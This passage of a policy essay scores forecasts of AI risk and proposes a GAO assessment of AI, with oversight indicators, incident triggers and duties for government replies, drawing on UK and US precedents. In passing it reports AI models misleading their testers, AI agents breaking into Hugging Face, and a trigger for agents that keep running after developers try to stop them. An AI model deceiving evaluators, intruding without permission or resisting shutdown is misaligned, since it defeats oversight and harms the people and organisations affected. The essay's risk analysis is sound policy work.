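Cohen's list of shocks that the reviews missed includes the attacks of 11 September 2001, the second Iraq war, the Arab Spring, the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's aggression in Ukraine. Events like these did more than long-term trends to determine where American forces fought. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, said in 2011 that the United States had "never once gotten it right" when predicting its next war.

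A tally of which claims proved correct measures an assessment's accuracy only on the subjects it covered. To find what it missed, scorers should also list the five or ten most important events since the last edition and count how many that edition described, even roughly.

### Scoring a British forecast of AI risk

In 2023 the UK government published forecasts of the risks from generative AI to 2025. It gave a percentage range for each of its probability terms, so the sixteen distinct forecasts that use those terms can be checked.

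| Forecast to 2025 | Probability given | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress will slow | Unlikely (25–35%) | No |
| Companies will release larger, better language models | Almost certain (95–100%) | Yes |
| Open-source models will improve | Almost certain | Yes |
| Open-source models will overtake the best commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | No |
| Less skilled attackers will manage attacks that were beyond them | Almost certain | Yes; criminals sell ready-made AI tools |
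| Activists and lone actors will use generative AI | Likely (55–75%) | Yes; police said the man behind a January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT to plan it |
| Criminals will adopt AI as fast as everyone else | Highly likely (80–90%) | Cannot tell; no reliable measure |
| Criminals will use it for more frequent and sophisticated fraud | Highly likely | Yes |
| Physical supply chains will still hinder sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
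| Physical security risks will rise | Likely | Cannot tell; no agreed measure |
| Unanticipated threats will emerge | Almost certain | Yes |
| AI will fully automate hacking | Unlikely | No, but it came close |
| Governments will lack full insight into companies' progress | Highly likely | Yes |
| Competition to build the best models will intensify | Almost certain | Yes |
| AI will speed up fields such as quantum computing, materials or biotechnology | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Partly |
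| Regulation will fail to anticipate developments | Highly likely | Cannot tell; too vague |

Twelve forecasts pointed the right way, one was partly right, three cannot be judged and none was clearly wrong. A Brier score allows comparison with other forecasters. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Using the midpoint of each forecast's probability range, the twelve clear cases score about 0.03.

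That is excellent, but six of the twelve were "almost certain" statements that few people would have disputed. The paper's omissions even count in favor of its prediction that unanticipated threats would emerge. It did not discuss AI agents or models that mislead their testers, and by October 2025 Bengio and colleagues were reporting laboratory evidence of both.

The paper's forecasts were hardest to check for slow-building risks. It said only that critical services "may" come to rely too heavily on fragile supply chains controlled by a few firms, a claim that can't be judged right or wrong. It also said that synthetic media "could" be a large proportion of online content by 2026. The detection company GPTZero classed 42% of LinkedIn posts as fully AI-written in July 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, but the forecast would not have been wrong even if the figure had been 4%.

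A correct forecast can also go out of date quickly. The paper's forecast that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 proved right. But in November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign. Eight months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A minister who still relied on the forecast in 2026 would have been badly misled.

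### What forecasters keep getting wrong

Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have proven records on other subjects, and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

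Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar mistake and acknowledged it early. In January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by December, with an 80% chance of it being under about 40 hours. Within two months METR had put one model at about 12 hours, and she said her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

This matters for the 2028 assessment's panel, which includes forecasters partly to balance company staff who might play down a danger. If forecasters again expect too little progress, the panel's estimates will be too low for any danger that grows with AI's abilities. Todd's results are still a weak reason to trust company leaders on everything, since he scored revenue and benchmarks, which are poor measures of harm. Naam's figures suggest that people who forecast from benchmarks can also expect too much of AI in ordinary work. It would be sensible to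 score each group separately on the same questions before deciding how much weight to give its next estimates.

### Updates, indicators and triggers for the 2028 assessment

GAO should publish a full edition every four years and a short update on the first Monday of December in each of the three years between. Companies would report their figures as of 31 August and deliver them by 30 September, which gives the three-month lag in the arithmetic above. Candidates in the 2032 election would then have figures from August 2031, which would be 14 months old on polling day. Without the updates, they would have only the 2028 figures, which would be more than four and a half years old by then.

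| Date | Publication | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2028 | Full edition | All entries, panel judgements and forecasts |
| 3 December 2029 | Update | Indicators, change since 2028, triggers reached |
| 2 December 2030 | Update | The same, with a midterm score of the 2028 forecasts |
| 1 December 2031 | Update | Indicators, change since 2028, triggers reached |
| 6 December 2032 | Full edition | New judgements, with final scores for 2028 |

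An update should be no longer than about ten pages. GAO would not convene the panel for it or change any definitions, which would save money and keep results comparable over time. GAO inspectors could visit one or two of the largest developers each year, so that every company has a thorough inspection between full editions.

The oversight indicators would be code read, experiments explained and time to recover, as in the illustrative entry. GAO would measure dependence by counting the hospitals, power companies and water companies that had worked for a full day without their AI systems in the past year. It would measure concentration by each AI supplier's share of what those organisations spend on AI. Nobody publishes baselines for dependence or concentration, so the 2028 edition would have to create them. Time horizons and cheating rates would appear separately as background, because METR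 or Gray Swan could change or drop them.

GAO would fix the triggers in the outline it publishes on 31 January 2028 and could change them only in a full edition.

| Trigger | Reason for the level |
|---|---|
| AI agents enter another organisation's computers without permission, or keep running after their developer tries to stop them | The Hugging Face break-in would have met it |
| The share of AI-written code that people read at any large developer falls by more than a third since the last full edition | On the illustrative trend it would fire in December 2030, when the share reaches 19%, down from 34% |
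| A developer's time to return to its earlier level of review passes 18 months | Twice the illustrative 2028 estimate |
| The failure of one AI service disrupts hospitals, power or water in two or more states for over 24 hours | It excludes brief and local faults |
| One supplier receives more than half of essential services' spending on AI, or two of the five largest developers agree to merge | It would catch a merger before the next annual figures |

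When a trigger fires, GAO would have 60 days to publish a special update on that subject alone, and the government would have a separate duty to respond. Sixty days is about as long as the UN panel took, and it leaves time to check whether an incident was what it first seemed. GAO would usually learn that the thresholds for code review and recovery time had been crossed while preparing an annual update, so these triggers would not make the information public sooner. They would require GAO to inspect the company and explain the change, when it might otherwise have only published the number.

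The forecasts need similar rules. For each of the three slow-building cases, the panel should forecast the answers to at least five questions, giving a date, a probability and a named source for each outcome. At least two should be questions on which members disagree, so that the panel cannot score well with safe forecasts alone. In 2032 the Academies committee, not GAO, should mark the forecasts, publish Brier scores for each group of panellists, and list the most important events that the 2028 edition did not mention. It should also report how many triggers fired and how many of those were false alarms. If most were false alarms, GAO should raise the thresholds. If something serious happened and no trigger fired, GAO should add one that would have caught it.

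## Requiring the government to respond

The only thing the draft mandate requires the government to do with the 2028 assessment's findings is respond to them by a set date. Lawmakers elsewhere have written this duty in very different ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | Real case | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Nobody has to reply | One paragraph on AI in a progress report a year later |
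| Hearing | US threat assessment | Agency heads testify in public if committees ask | A hearing on 18 March 2026, with no duty to report back |
| Ministerial statement | UK Annual Resilience Statement | A government promise, once a year | A statement on 14 July 2026, days before a change of prime minister |
| Written reply by a deadline | UK fiscal risk reports | The Treasury replies within a year | Regular replies and some new policy, but little improvement in the outlook |
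| Accept or reject each finding, with reasons | UK Covid-19 Inquiry | No legal duty; the Inquiry asks for a reply within six months | A reply on time, with one major proposal openly refused |
| Funded programme | UK climate adaptation programme | A new programme after each five-yearly risk assessment, with no duty to fund it | Three programmes, the latest of which the official advisers call inadequate |

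### Publication, hearings and statements

A government that only has to publish an assessment can do so without following up, as Britain's largely did after the Chronic Risks Analysis. Publication is still useful to businesses and reporters, but it requires almost nothing of ministers, which may be why it is so common.

A hearing exposes an official to questions. The heads of the US intelligence agencies used to present their threat assessment in public by custom. President Trump publicly rebuked them after the 2019 hearing, and in 2020 intelligence officials asked the committees to skip the open session. The public got neither a hearing nor a written assessment that year. In December 2020, Congress made the public presentation a legal requirement.

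Gabbard gave the 2026 briefing under that law. ODNI's text of her remarks has three paragraphs on AI and also covers migration, fentanyl, missiles and the war with Iran. She went a little further than the written assessment by warning of machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests. Senators could press her on this, but she was the wrong person to ask about remedies because an intelligence director has no authority over how American companies check their code.

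A ministerial statement comes from someone who can act, but it does not commit the next government to anything. The British government has promised to update Parliament every year on the risks the country faces and how well prepared it is. On 14 July 2026 Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, announced a campaign to help households prepare for emergencies, a large home defence exercise in 2027 and a consultation on a bigger role for mayors. The Cabinet Office also quotes him on criminals' use of AI in cyber attacks and on the opportunities AI offers for the economy and security. About a week later the country had a new prime minister, and Otchere (2026), in *After a summer of 'heatstorms,' can Britain's new Prime Minister deliver*, was already asking whether he would put climate risks on his agenda.

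The debate after a statement can also go off topic. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, the opposition's reply to the 2025 statement opened with a joke that the national emergency alert test would fall on the speaker's birthday, then turned to borrowing and the economy.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended something stronger, a published report at least every three years that would list the recommendations ministers had received, whether they had accepted each one, and what it would cost to leave the risks unaddressed. In an implementation update, the UK government (2025) marked this recommendation "closed" and pointed to the annual statement and the resilience plan that came with it. Neither has to list which recommendations were accepted or rejected.

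### A written reply by a deadline

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the independent body that forecasts Britain's public finances. According to its web page for the *Fiscal risk report* (2017), Parliament approved new rules in October 2015 requiring a report on fiscal risks at least every two years and a formal government reply within a year. The report is now annual. HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), which the Treasury must lay before Parliament under a 2011 act, keeps the one-year limit for the government's reply.

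The Treasury took the full year allowed for its first reply, in July 2018. It answered the July 2022 report alongside the March 2023 Budget (Office for Budget Responsibility, 2023). It took nine months to answer the September 2024 report, replying on 11 June 2025, about four weeks before the next report came out (HM Treasury, 2025). It answered that one in only four months. A one-year limit is too long for an annual report, because the reply can arrive just before the next report.

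The latest reply, the UK government's *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025), came out on Budget day. Much of it lists policies the government had already announced, but it also contains new decisions on problems the OBR had raised. The OBR had warned that fuel duty would disappear as drivers switched to electric cars, and the Budget introduced a duty on those cars. The Treasury also published guidance on private debts that the state might have to cover in a crisis, with a £15 million fund to reduce them.

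It is hard to know how much of this the reply caused, since a chancellor short of money had other reasons to tax electric cars. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that the new duty will replace only about a quarter of the lost fuel duty. On pensions, the government pointed in its reply to a new commission and a review of the state pension age, which may lead to savings but are not decisions.

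The overall outlook has hardly improved. According to AJ Bell's *UK public finances on 'unsustainable' path*, the OBR wrote in July 2025 that efforts to repair the public finances had had "only limited and temporary success", because governments had reversed planned tax rises and abandoned spending cuts. A year later it found that almost all its 50-year scenarios led to unsustainable debt, and that early action would cost much less than late action. The pandemic and the energy crisis caused much of the damage, so blaming the reply procedure would be unfair. But a ministry can meet the deadline every time without reducing the risk, partly because the charter does not require it to address each finding.

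In Finland, Parliament's 17-member Committee for the Future writes the reply to the government's Report on the Future. This gets members of several parties to study a long-term problem together, which a reply from a ministry doesn't do. The constitution then requires the government to report every year on what it has done about Parliament's decisions. However, the subject usually changes with each report, from climate and energy in 2009 to sustainable growth and well-being in 2013 and the future of work in 2017. A committee that answered a report on automation might not see the subject again for a decade.

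### Accepting or rejecting each finding

Requiring a minister to respond to each finding separately makes it harder to skip the awkward ones. The Inquiries Act 2005 does not oblige the government to respond to a public inquiry, but the Covid-19 Inquiry asks for a reply within six months. The inquiry published its first report, on preparedness, on 18 July 2024, and the government replied on 16 January 2025. An implementation update followed in July.

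The update goes through all ten recommendations in order, so readers can see where the government disagreed. Ministers declined to create an independent statutory body for preparedness, saying that existing scrutiny and new panels of outside experts would be enough. They promised to publish the panels' conclusions and the actions taken in response. They also rejected a single UK-wide strategy as unwieldy because the devolved governments have their own responsibilities. Both reasons are debatable, and publishing them lets critics challenge them.

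The weakness is that the government judged its own progress on the recommendations. It closed two of them after less than a year, including the one on published reports.

The charter sets a stricter requirement for welfare spending, on which the government sets itself a cap. If the OBR finds that forecast spending exceeds the cap, the work and pensions secretary must either propose measures to bring it back down or explain to the House of Commons why the breach is justified. Members then debate and vote on the response, normally within 28 sitting days. Ministers chose to justify breaches in 2015, after dropping cuts to tax credits, and again after the 2024 Budget, and the Commons accepted both explanations.

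A government with a majority will usually win that vote, so the procedure does little to hold spending down, but it does force a named minister to defend a specific number in public. A rule like this requires such a number, which is another reason to build the AI assessment on indicators.

### A duty to produce a programme

The *Climate Change Act 2008* goes furthest. It sets out a five-step cycle for adaptation, or preparing for the effects of climate change.

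1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent statutory body of advisers, gives its advice at least six months before each risk assessment is due.
2. The minister lays a risk assessment before Parliament at least every five years. The minister may delay it, but must publish the reasons and a new date.
3. The minister lays an adaptation programme "as soon as is reasonably practicable", setting out objectives, policies and timescales that address the risks.
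4. The committee reports every two years on whether the government is carrying out the programme.
5. The minister replies to the points in that report by 15 October, under section 37 of the act, in the part headed *The Committee on Climate Change*.

Unlike most American reporting duties, the cycle has survived changes of government and prime minister since 2008. Ministers have laid three risk assessments and three programmes. But the latest programme, for 2023 to 2028, has not done what the act intended. The committee found that the programme was not adequately preparing the country and, in its latest advice, called the national approach to adaptation "not fit for purpose", according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). The Audit Committee, a cross-party group in the House of Commons, opened its inquiry in September, after the hottest summer since records began in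 1884.

Part of the problem is that the act requires "objectives" but does not specify how precise they must be. In 2025 the Climate Change Committee reported that almost every indicator of progress lacked a target, and asked ministers to develop clear objectives that year. In its *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025), the UK government promised measurable objectives in the next programme, due in 2028, twenty years after the act.

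Campaigners had argued in court that the act required specific and measurable objectives (Local Government Lawyer, *The National Adaptation Programme and climate change litigation*), but the High Court dismissed their case in October 2024. Campaigners did much better on emissions, for which the same act sets numerical limits. The court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that ministers' plans for meeting those limits were unlawful. A drafter who wants measurable objectives should therefore write them into the law. In May 2026, the Climate Change Committee proposed 21 objectives for national adaptation, with measurable targets where the evidence allows (Climate Change Committee, 2026).

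The act also does not require ministers to fund the programme. The committee asked the government to tag spending on climate resilience in budgets, so that anyone could see the total. In its reply, the government described its guidance on appraising projects and added that public spending was only one way to meet its objectives, but did not say whether it would tag the spending.

The Netherlands has come closer to a funded duty with its Delta Programme for flood safety and fresh water. Under an act in force since 2012, a government commissioner proposes the programme every year, ministers send it to parliament with the national budget, and a dedicated fund provides more than €1 billion a year for it. An AI programme would lack two of its advantages. The Dutch remember the flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people, and their laws set a required standard for each stretch of flood defence,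 so engineers can work out what the money should buy.

### Deadlines that move

The 15 October deadline for climate replies has become less firm. Ministers may extend it by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects, and they did so in three consecutive years. In 2023 they had until 31 October, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report* (2023). The 2025 reply came out on 29 October. Parliament's committee on such orders drew that year's extension to members' attention, according to the UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025). A two-week delay does no harm, but a deadline that ministers can extend every year does little to bind them.

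The 2024 extension was easier to defend because a general election on 4 July had brought in a new government two weeks before the advisers reported on the old government's record. NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024) gives the new deadline as 19 December. Miliband (2024) sent the reply, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*, two days earlier.

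The new ministers readily accepted the finding that their predecessors had been off track. *Is UK government doing enough to get net zero back on track*, from the Institution of Civil Engineers, found that the new government was more ambitious but gave too little detail on how it would deal with the advisers' main concerns. Five months was enough time to reply but probably not to produce a programme, so it makes sense to set a new government separate dates for the reply and the programme.

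### Objections to a strong duty

Officials may write replies just to be done with the recommendations. When the government responded to the Committee on Climate Change in 2019, the committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said the government had "a plan for a plan" to reduce emissions (Committee on Climate Change, *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report*, 2019). The 2025 adaptation reply had to cover four programme-wide recommendations, a set of priority ones and every remaining recommendation for each sector. With that many to answer, officials will tend to paste in whatever their department is already doing.

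The usual remedy is to have the authors check the result. The Climate Change Committee assesses progress on each accepted recommendation in its next report, and the OBR's 2023 edition went back over 50 risks to see how they had changed and what the government had done. This helps only if the authors decide when an item is complete, and having fewer items also helps.

A second worry is that authors will soften their findings to get them accepted. Britain's two advisory bodies provide some evidence against this. The OBR depends on the Treasury for its budget and gave the Treasury the final text of the July 2026 report four days before publication. The OBR still reported that the public finances were heading for an unsustainable path, and said that nobody in government had pressed it to change anything. The Climate Change Committee's verdict on adaptation was at least as harsh. This evidence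 is only partly reassuring, because outsiders cannot see findings that authors left out.

The danger may be greater at GAO, which measures its own performance partly by the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out. This gives it a mild incentive to recommend what agencies will accept. Congress could remove the incentive by excluding the AI assessment's recommendations from that measure.

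A duty to reply doesn't require the government to agree. This answers the most principled objection, which is that voters elect governments, not auditors or scientists, so an administration that won office by promising to build AI faster should not have to follow a plan written by GAO. The Climate Change Committee states that the government need not accept its exact recommendations and may take other routes to the same goal. The Treasury uses the OBR's forecasts but may disagree with them if it explains why to Parliament.

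The objection still has some force, because whoever writes the questions partly controls what the government has to discuss. That is a good reason to limit the number of findings. The objection also has a constitutional side in the United States, where presidents have long maintained that Congress cannot order them to propose legislation, since the Constitution leaves that to their judgement. An American response duty should therefore require department heads to say what they will do with their existing powers and whether those powers are enough.

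### Who owns a finding

A written response still needs someone accountable for it. In June 2026 the security minister, Angela Eagle, told the Commons that Britain's national risk assessment "embeds clear accountability" for lead departments across all risks (transcript in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). By contrast, a UK parliamentary committee that examined the National Security Strategy had described "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments were responsible for what. Ramsay (2026), a Green member of Parliament, warns in *The government must take more responsibility for climate adaptation* that adaptation could become "everyone's responsibility and nobody's job".

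One solution is to appoint a minister solely responsible for resilience. Eagle argued against this before another UK Parliament committee, because risks are becoming more interconnected and her own post already joined related work in two departments. She is probably right that a separate minister would struggle to direct departments that have the staff and the money. But several departments can share the work on a finding while one person signs the response. This is especially important for AI, because the Chronic Risks Analysis named no owner for it.

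### The response duty for the 2028 assessment

American law already requires agencies to respond to GAO recommendations. The head of the agency concerned must send Congress a written statement within 180 days on what the agency has done or plans to do. Agencies must also explain in their yearly budget documents why they have not carried out older recommendations. GAO can use these rules from the first edition, but they cover individual agencies. The AI mandate would need to assign responsibility for findings that cross departments, require the government to clearly accept or reject recommendations, and require a funding figure.

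| Element | Rule for the 2028 edition |
|---|---|
| Findings | GAO numbers its main findings, with a limit of ten, and states for each one what improvement would look like on the indicator. |
| Owner | The act names one office for each subject: the Secretary of Commerce for oversight of AI's own work, the Secretary of Homeland Security for essential services and loss of control, and the Attorney General for concentration. |
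| Deadline | Each owner publishes a signed reply by 1 June 2029. Nobody can extend the date by order. |
| Answer | The owner accepts the finding, accepts it by another route, rejects it or remains undecided, and gives reasons. An undecided answer lapses on 4 February 2030, when GAO records it as a rejection. |
| Target | An accepted finding comes with a number and a date, in GAO's own units. |
| Budget line | The president's budget request, due on 4 February 2030, shows the amount for each accepted finding, even if it is zero. |
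| Review | GAO alone decides whether an action is complete. Each annual update prints the reply next to the latest figure, and the 2032 edition judges the results. |
| Silence | GAO publishes "no reply" under the owner's name, and the committees call that person to a public hearing within 30 days. |
| Special update | The owner replies within 60 days of publication. |

The reply is due 179 days after publication on 4 December 2028, so it fits the existing law. By then a new administration will have been in office for more than four months, and agencies will be sending their draft strategic plans to the White House budget office. Many junior posts will still be empty, and career officials will probably write much of the text. The budget line is due later, which gives the new appointees time to make the larger decisions. That later date is close to the one-year mark recommended in Cohen's study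 of defence reviews.

The response requirement needs a clause covering elections. The duty to respond belongs to the office, so whoever holds the post on the deadline must sign, even in an acting capacity. By 12 January 2029, eight days before the inauguration, the outgoing officials responsible for responding should leave a short factual note, which GAO would publish, on what their departments are already doing. They would not have to take a position on findings that their successors will have to act on.

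A special update could create a harder case. Suppose AI agents break into a power company in September 2032, GAO reports in November and the reply is due in early January 2033, after an election but before the new president takes office. The serving owner should still answer on time, because the danger will continue during the handover. The successor could replace that answer by 1 June, with both versions published. If the deadline instead falls after the inauguration, it should move to 1 June, with no further extension. This would give a new owner time to read the file, as British ministers had in 2024, without letting them delay every reply.

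### Testing it on shrinking oversight

GAO's first finding would use the illustrative figures for December 2028, in which people read 34% of AI-written code and the companies would need nine months to return to the 2026 level. The Secretary of Commerce is a reasonable choice to respond because NIST, which tests AI models, is part of the department.

Under a duty like the British Treasury's, the secretary could reply that the department takes the matter seriously and is working with industry on guidance. The reply would be on time and probably true. Under the draft duty, GAO would record the same reply as undecided, because it contains neither a choice nor a number.

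Suppose instead that the secretary accepts the finding but addresses it in a different way. People do not need to read the code for a video game, so the target covers only software that hospitals, power companies and water companies run. By December 2031, a person will read at least half of the AI-written changes to that software, a share that GAO can check. The secretary asks Congress for $60 million a year to pay for inspectors and train reviewers.

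Even if Congress granted the money in full, it would not arrive until October 2030, when the 2031 fiscal year begins. If the share kept falling by a quarter a year, it would be about 20% by then, and some of the engineers who could have trained new reviewers would have left. The June reply therefore has to include a measure that needs no new money. For example, the government could buy software for its own hospitals only if a person had read the changes.

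The secretary could also reject the finding, arguing that AI reviewers catch more faults than tired people do. This is a reasonable position, and GAO could not overrule it, but the secretary would have to say what evidence would change the decision. For example, the secretary could promise to reconsider if AI reviewers missed more of the serious faults than people did in the planted-fault trial.

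The illustrative trend would trigger a special update in December 2030. GAO would publish the update by 31 January 2031, and the secretary would have to reply again by 1 April, including the results of the trial if the department had run it. A rejection would have caused a delay of about two years, which is a long time when companies are losing the skill. The delay would still be shorter than the wait for the next full edition, and the second reply would come well before the 2032 campaign.

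The duty is weakest if the secretary accepts the finding but has no legal power over a private company's review of its own code. An honest secretary would say so, and the matter would then pass to Congress, which has no duty to respond. As Finland's arrangement suggests, the committees that receive the assessment could commit in their own rules to publishing a response by 30 September 2029. For each finding whose owner has reported a lack of power, they would say whether they will legislate. Either chamber could waive the rule at any time, but its members would have to do so openly.

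## Judging whether an assessment changed what governments did

A government can answer every finding on time and still do only what it had already planned. Before renewing the 2028 assessment, Congress would need to know whether that had happened. This is difficult to find out because officials read many reports and rarely record which ones changed their minds.

### Why influence is hard to show

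Officials often write about a danger because ministers are already worried about it, so a policy that appears a year after an assessment may not be a result of the assessment. It is just as easy to miss an assessment's influence as to credit it wrongly, because a few officials can use an argument from it in private meetings for years without any published document showing this.

The people who know most about an assessment's effects are usually the ones who worked on it, but they are poor judges because anyone who has spent 18 months on a review would like to think it mattered. Ministers may understate its influence because they would rather present a policy as the government's own idea than as an auditor's suggestion.

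Cohen, in his RAND history of a dozen American defence reviews, calls judging their impact "a murky endeavor". He considers press criticism as a measure, but a good strategy chooses winners and losers, and the losers complain. Bad coverage can therefore be a sign of a useful document. He also mentions a 2017 study in which Mark Cancian and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, looked at whether a review's ideas outlived the administration that published it. Ideas that both parties already shared would pass that test even if the review had no influence.

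### Four questions to ask

Four questions give a more useful test.

| Question | Evidence to look for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors name the risk? | The entry, its date and its scenario | A heading so broad that it covers almost any later event |
| Did anyone get the job or the money? | A named office, staff, a budget line | An owner with no budget, or old spending under a new title |
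| Did anything change before the harm? | Dated rules, purchases, exercises and hiring | Preparation for a different version of the danger |
| Would it have changed anyway? | Plans older than the assessment; similar bodies that had no assessment | A crisis, an election or a budget cut in the same months |

Many risks appear on Britain's register without a clear record of what the government spends on them. Severe space weather, which can damage power grids and satellites, joined the public register in 2012. More than a decade later, according to New Power's *Government could do more to prepare for space weather effects, says NAO*, auditors found that the government did not know its total spending on the risk and had not set out how resilient it wanted the country to be. Some of the spending also protects against other dangers, which makes a total harder to calculate, but without a total or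 a target nobody can tell whether the entry has had any effect.

Nobody can be certain what a government would have done without an assessment. The best evidence that an assessment made a difference is that a proposal had been stuck for some time and moved once the assessment began, while the same people still supported and opposed it. A later policy that resembles a recommendation is the weakest evidence.

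### What American security reviews changed

Two studies have looked closely at whether American reviews changed what the government did. Tama examined the four-yearly reviews in the departments of defence, homeland security, state and energy. He used government documents and interviews with more than 60 people between February 2011 and September 2016, most of whom spoke on condition of anonymity. They included officials from the four departments, the White House budget office, the National Security Council, Congress and GAO, as well as outside management experts. This range is a strength because budget office staff have less reason to praise a review than the people who wrote it.

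The clearest gains were in coordination. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had assembled from 22 agencies in 2002, used its first review in 2010 to agree on five missions. Officials and homeland security experts generally saw this list as the review's most important contribution. Tama points out that planners could have written a similar list without a review. But the review required the agency heads to meet, and they discovered how differently they saw their work. The department then reorganised its accounts around the missions. Before that, its central budget office had no standard categories and could not easily compare what different agencies spent on related programmes.

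The new accounts did not noticeably change where the money went. Planners had tried to rank the priorities within each mission but gave up when the agencies could not agree. Nobody senior had the job of carrying the review out. The immigration enforcement agency rewrote its strategy to match the review, but the federal disaster agency did not.

At the Pentagon, Tama found some specific effects. During the 2010 defence review, which the Pentagon calls the QDR, mid-level officials won approval for new units that would disable weapons of mass destruction and help state governors respond to them. Powerful parts of the department had resisted the idea. This is fairly good evidence of influence because the opposition existed before the review and lost during it. Gordon Adams, a defence expert, told Tama that a secretary's staff could walk around the building repeating "The QDR says X, so we need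 to do X".

During the 2010 review, planners also developed the idea of moving resources towards Asia. The government later stationed troops in Australia and sent more ships to the Pacific. But Tama found that no review had substantially changed overall defence strategy and force structure, or the division of money between the army, navy and air force. Hundreds of officials took part, and each service set up its own office to defend its interests. They found it much easier to agree on something new than on what to cut.

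Senior leaders made a difference in all of these cases. Tama concluded that a review's impact depends heavily on whether leaders give it a clear direction, spend their own time on it and push for the results afterwards. In an earlier book on national security commissions, he argued that outside panels can bring about reform when a crisis has created demand for it. Both conditions make it harder to isolate the document's effect, since a determined secretary or a Congress alarmed by a crisis might have acted without it.

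### Budget cuts and modest expectations

Cohen compared what each review set out to do with what followed. He had no classified material, and he interviewed more people from the defence secretary's office and Congress than from the armed services. He therefore probably heard less from the people who stood to lose funding.

He found that budget cuts drove decisions more than world events did, at least in the short term. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld brought forward the publication of that year's review without rethinking its main conclusions. Later reviews kept adding duties, such as counterterrorism and protecting the homeland, while the armed forces got smaller. A plan from the early 1990s gave the Air Force about 1,870 fighters and the 2014 review gave it 971, although the two counts are not quite comparable.

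Decisions about individual weapons also tended to happen outside the reviews. The Army's Crusader artillery system survived a 2001 review that emphasised rapid deployment, although Rumsfeld thought the system the opposite of agile. The Pentagon cancelled it the following May. Robert Gates made his main cuts in 2009, before the 2010 review was properly under way. Some observers told Cohen that Gates acted then partly because he thought a review was the wrong place for such choices.

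On Asia, Cohen is more sceptical than Tama. He saw little evidence that the emphasis on Asia had moved budget shares from the Army to the Navy and Air Force, which would have the main role there. The Army's share rose in the mid-2000s because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, then fell back. Cohen also gives more credit for the shift to the 2012 defence guidance, in which President Obama took a personal interest. The two accounts are compatible, because a navy can send more of its existing ships to the Pacific without receiving a larger share of the budget. But whether the 2010 review seems influential depends on whether it is judged by ship deployments, as Tama's account would suggest, or by budget shares.

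Cohen attributes the limited effect to politics. A review has to satisfy Congress and the White House on the total budget, and the services on how to divide it. During the work on the 2014 review, Pentagon policy officials wanted to cut the Army sharply to fit the 2012 guidance, but the Army's chief of staff objected. The deputy secretary dropped the idea because the gain did not seem worth a public fight in Congress. Congress likes strategy in general but seldom moves money for strategic reasons.

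He then argues that modest influence may be right. The reviews predicted trends much better than shocks, so if the Pentagon had reorganised itself around each new forecast, it would often have prepared for the wrong war. Small steps leave room to correct a mistake. This is a good argument for armies, but it is weaker for slow-building AI risk, which is a trend that becomes harder to reverse with time. In the illustrative case, the share of AI-written code that people read falls from 34% in 2028 to 11% in 2032. If the assessment led to a cautious policy that slowed the fall from a quarter a year to a fifth, the share in 2032 would still be only 14%. The assessment would have changed what the government did, but with little effect on the outcome.

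### The pandemic Britain prepared for

Britain passed most of the test on pandemic influenza and was still badly prepared in 2020. The first public register, in 2008, rated an influenza pandemic as the emergency with the highest impact, and later editions kept it there. The health department was responsible for the risk, had a national strategy from 2011, and spent £424 million on stocks of Tamiflu, an influenza drug. Those stocks owed little to the register, because the government had placed its first large order in 2005 after an outbreak of bird flu in Asia.

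In the register, officials treated other new diseases as a much smaller danger than pandemic influenza. In the 2017 edition, they estimated that an influenza pandemic could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. They expected an outbreak of a different new infection to make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 was in the second category, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

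In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and traced much of the failure to how officials assessed risk. They had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario, planning mainly to cope with its illness and deaths and giving too little thought to preventing the spread. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus, so planners had little reason to prepare mass testing and contact tracing, or to study what a lockdown would involve. The Inquiry also criticised the weak connection between the assessment and the plans, and the neglect of people whom a pandemic would hit hardest.

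The scenario misled planners partly because it was detailed. A reasonable worst case helps a hospital estimate how many beds it may need, but readers may mistake one example for the whole category. The government did have warnings of other possibilities. In February 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, which is caused by a coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. That October they rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 they had completed work on eight. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning.

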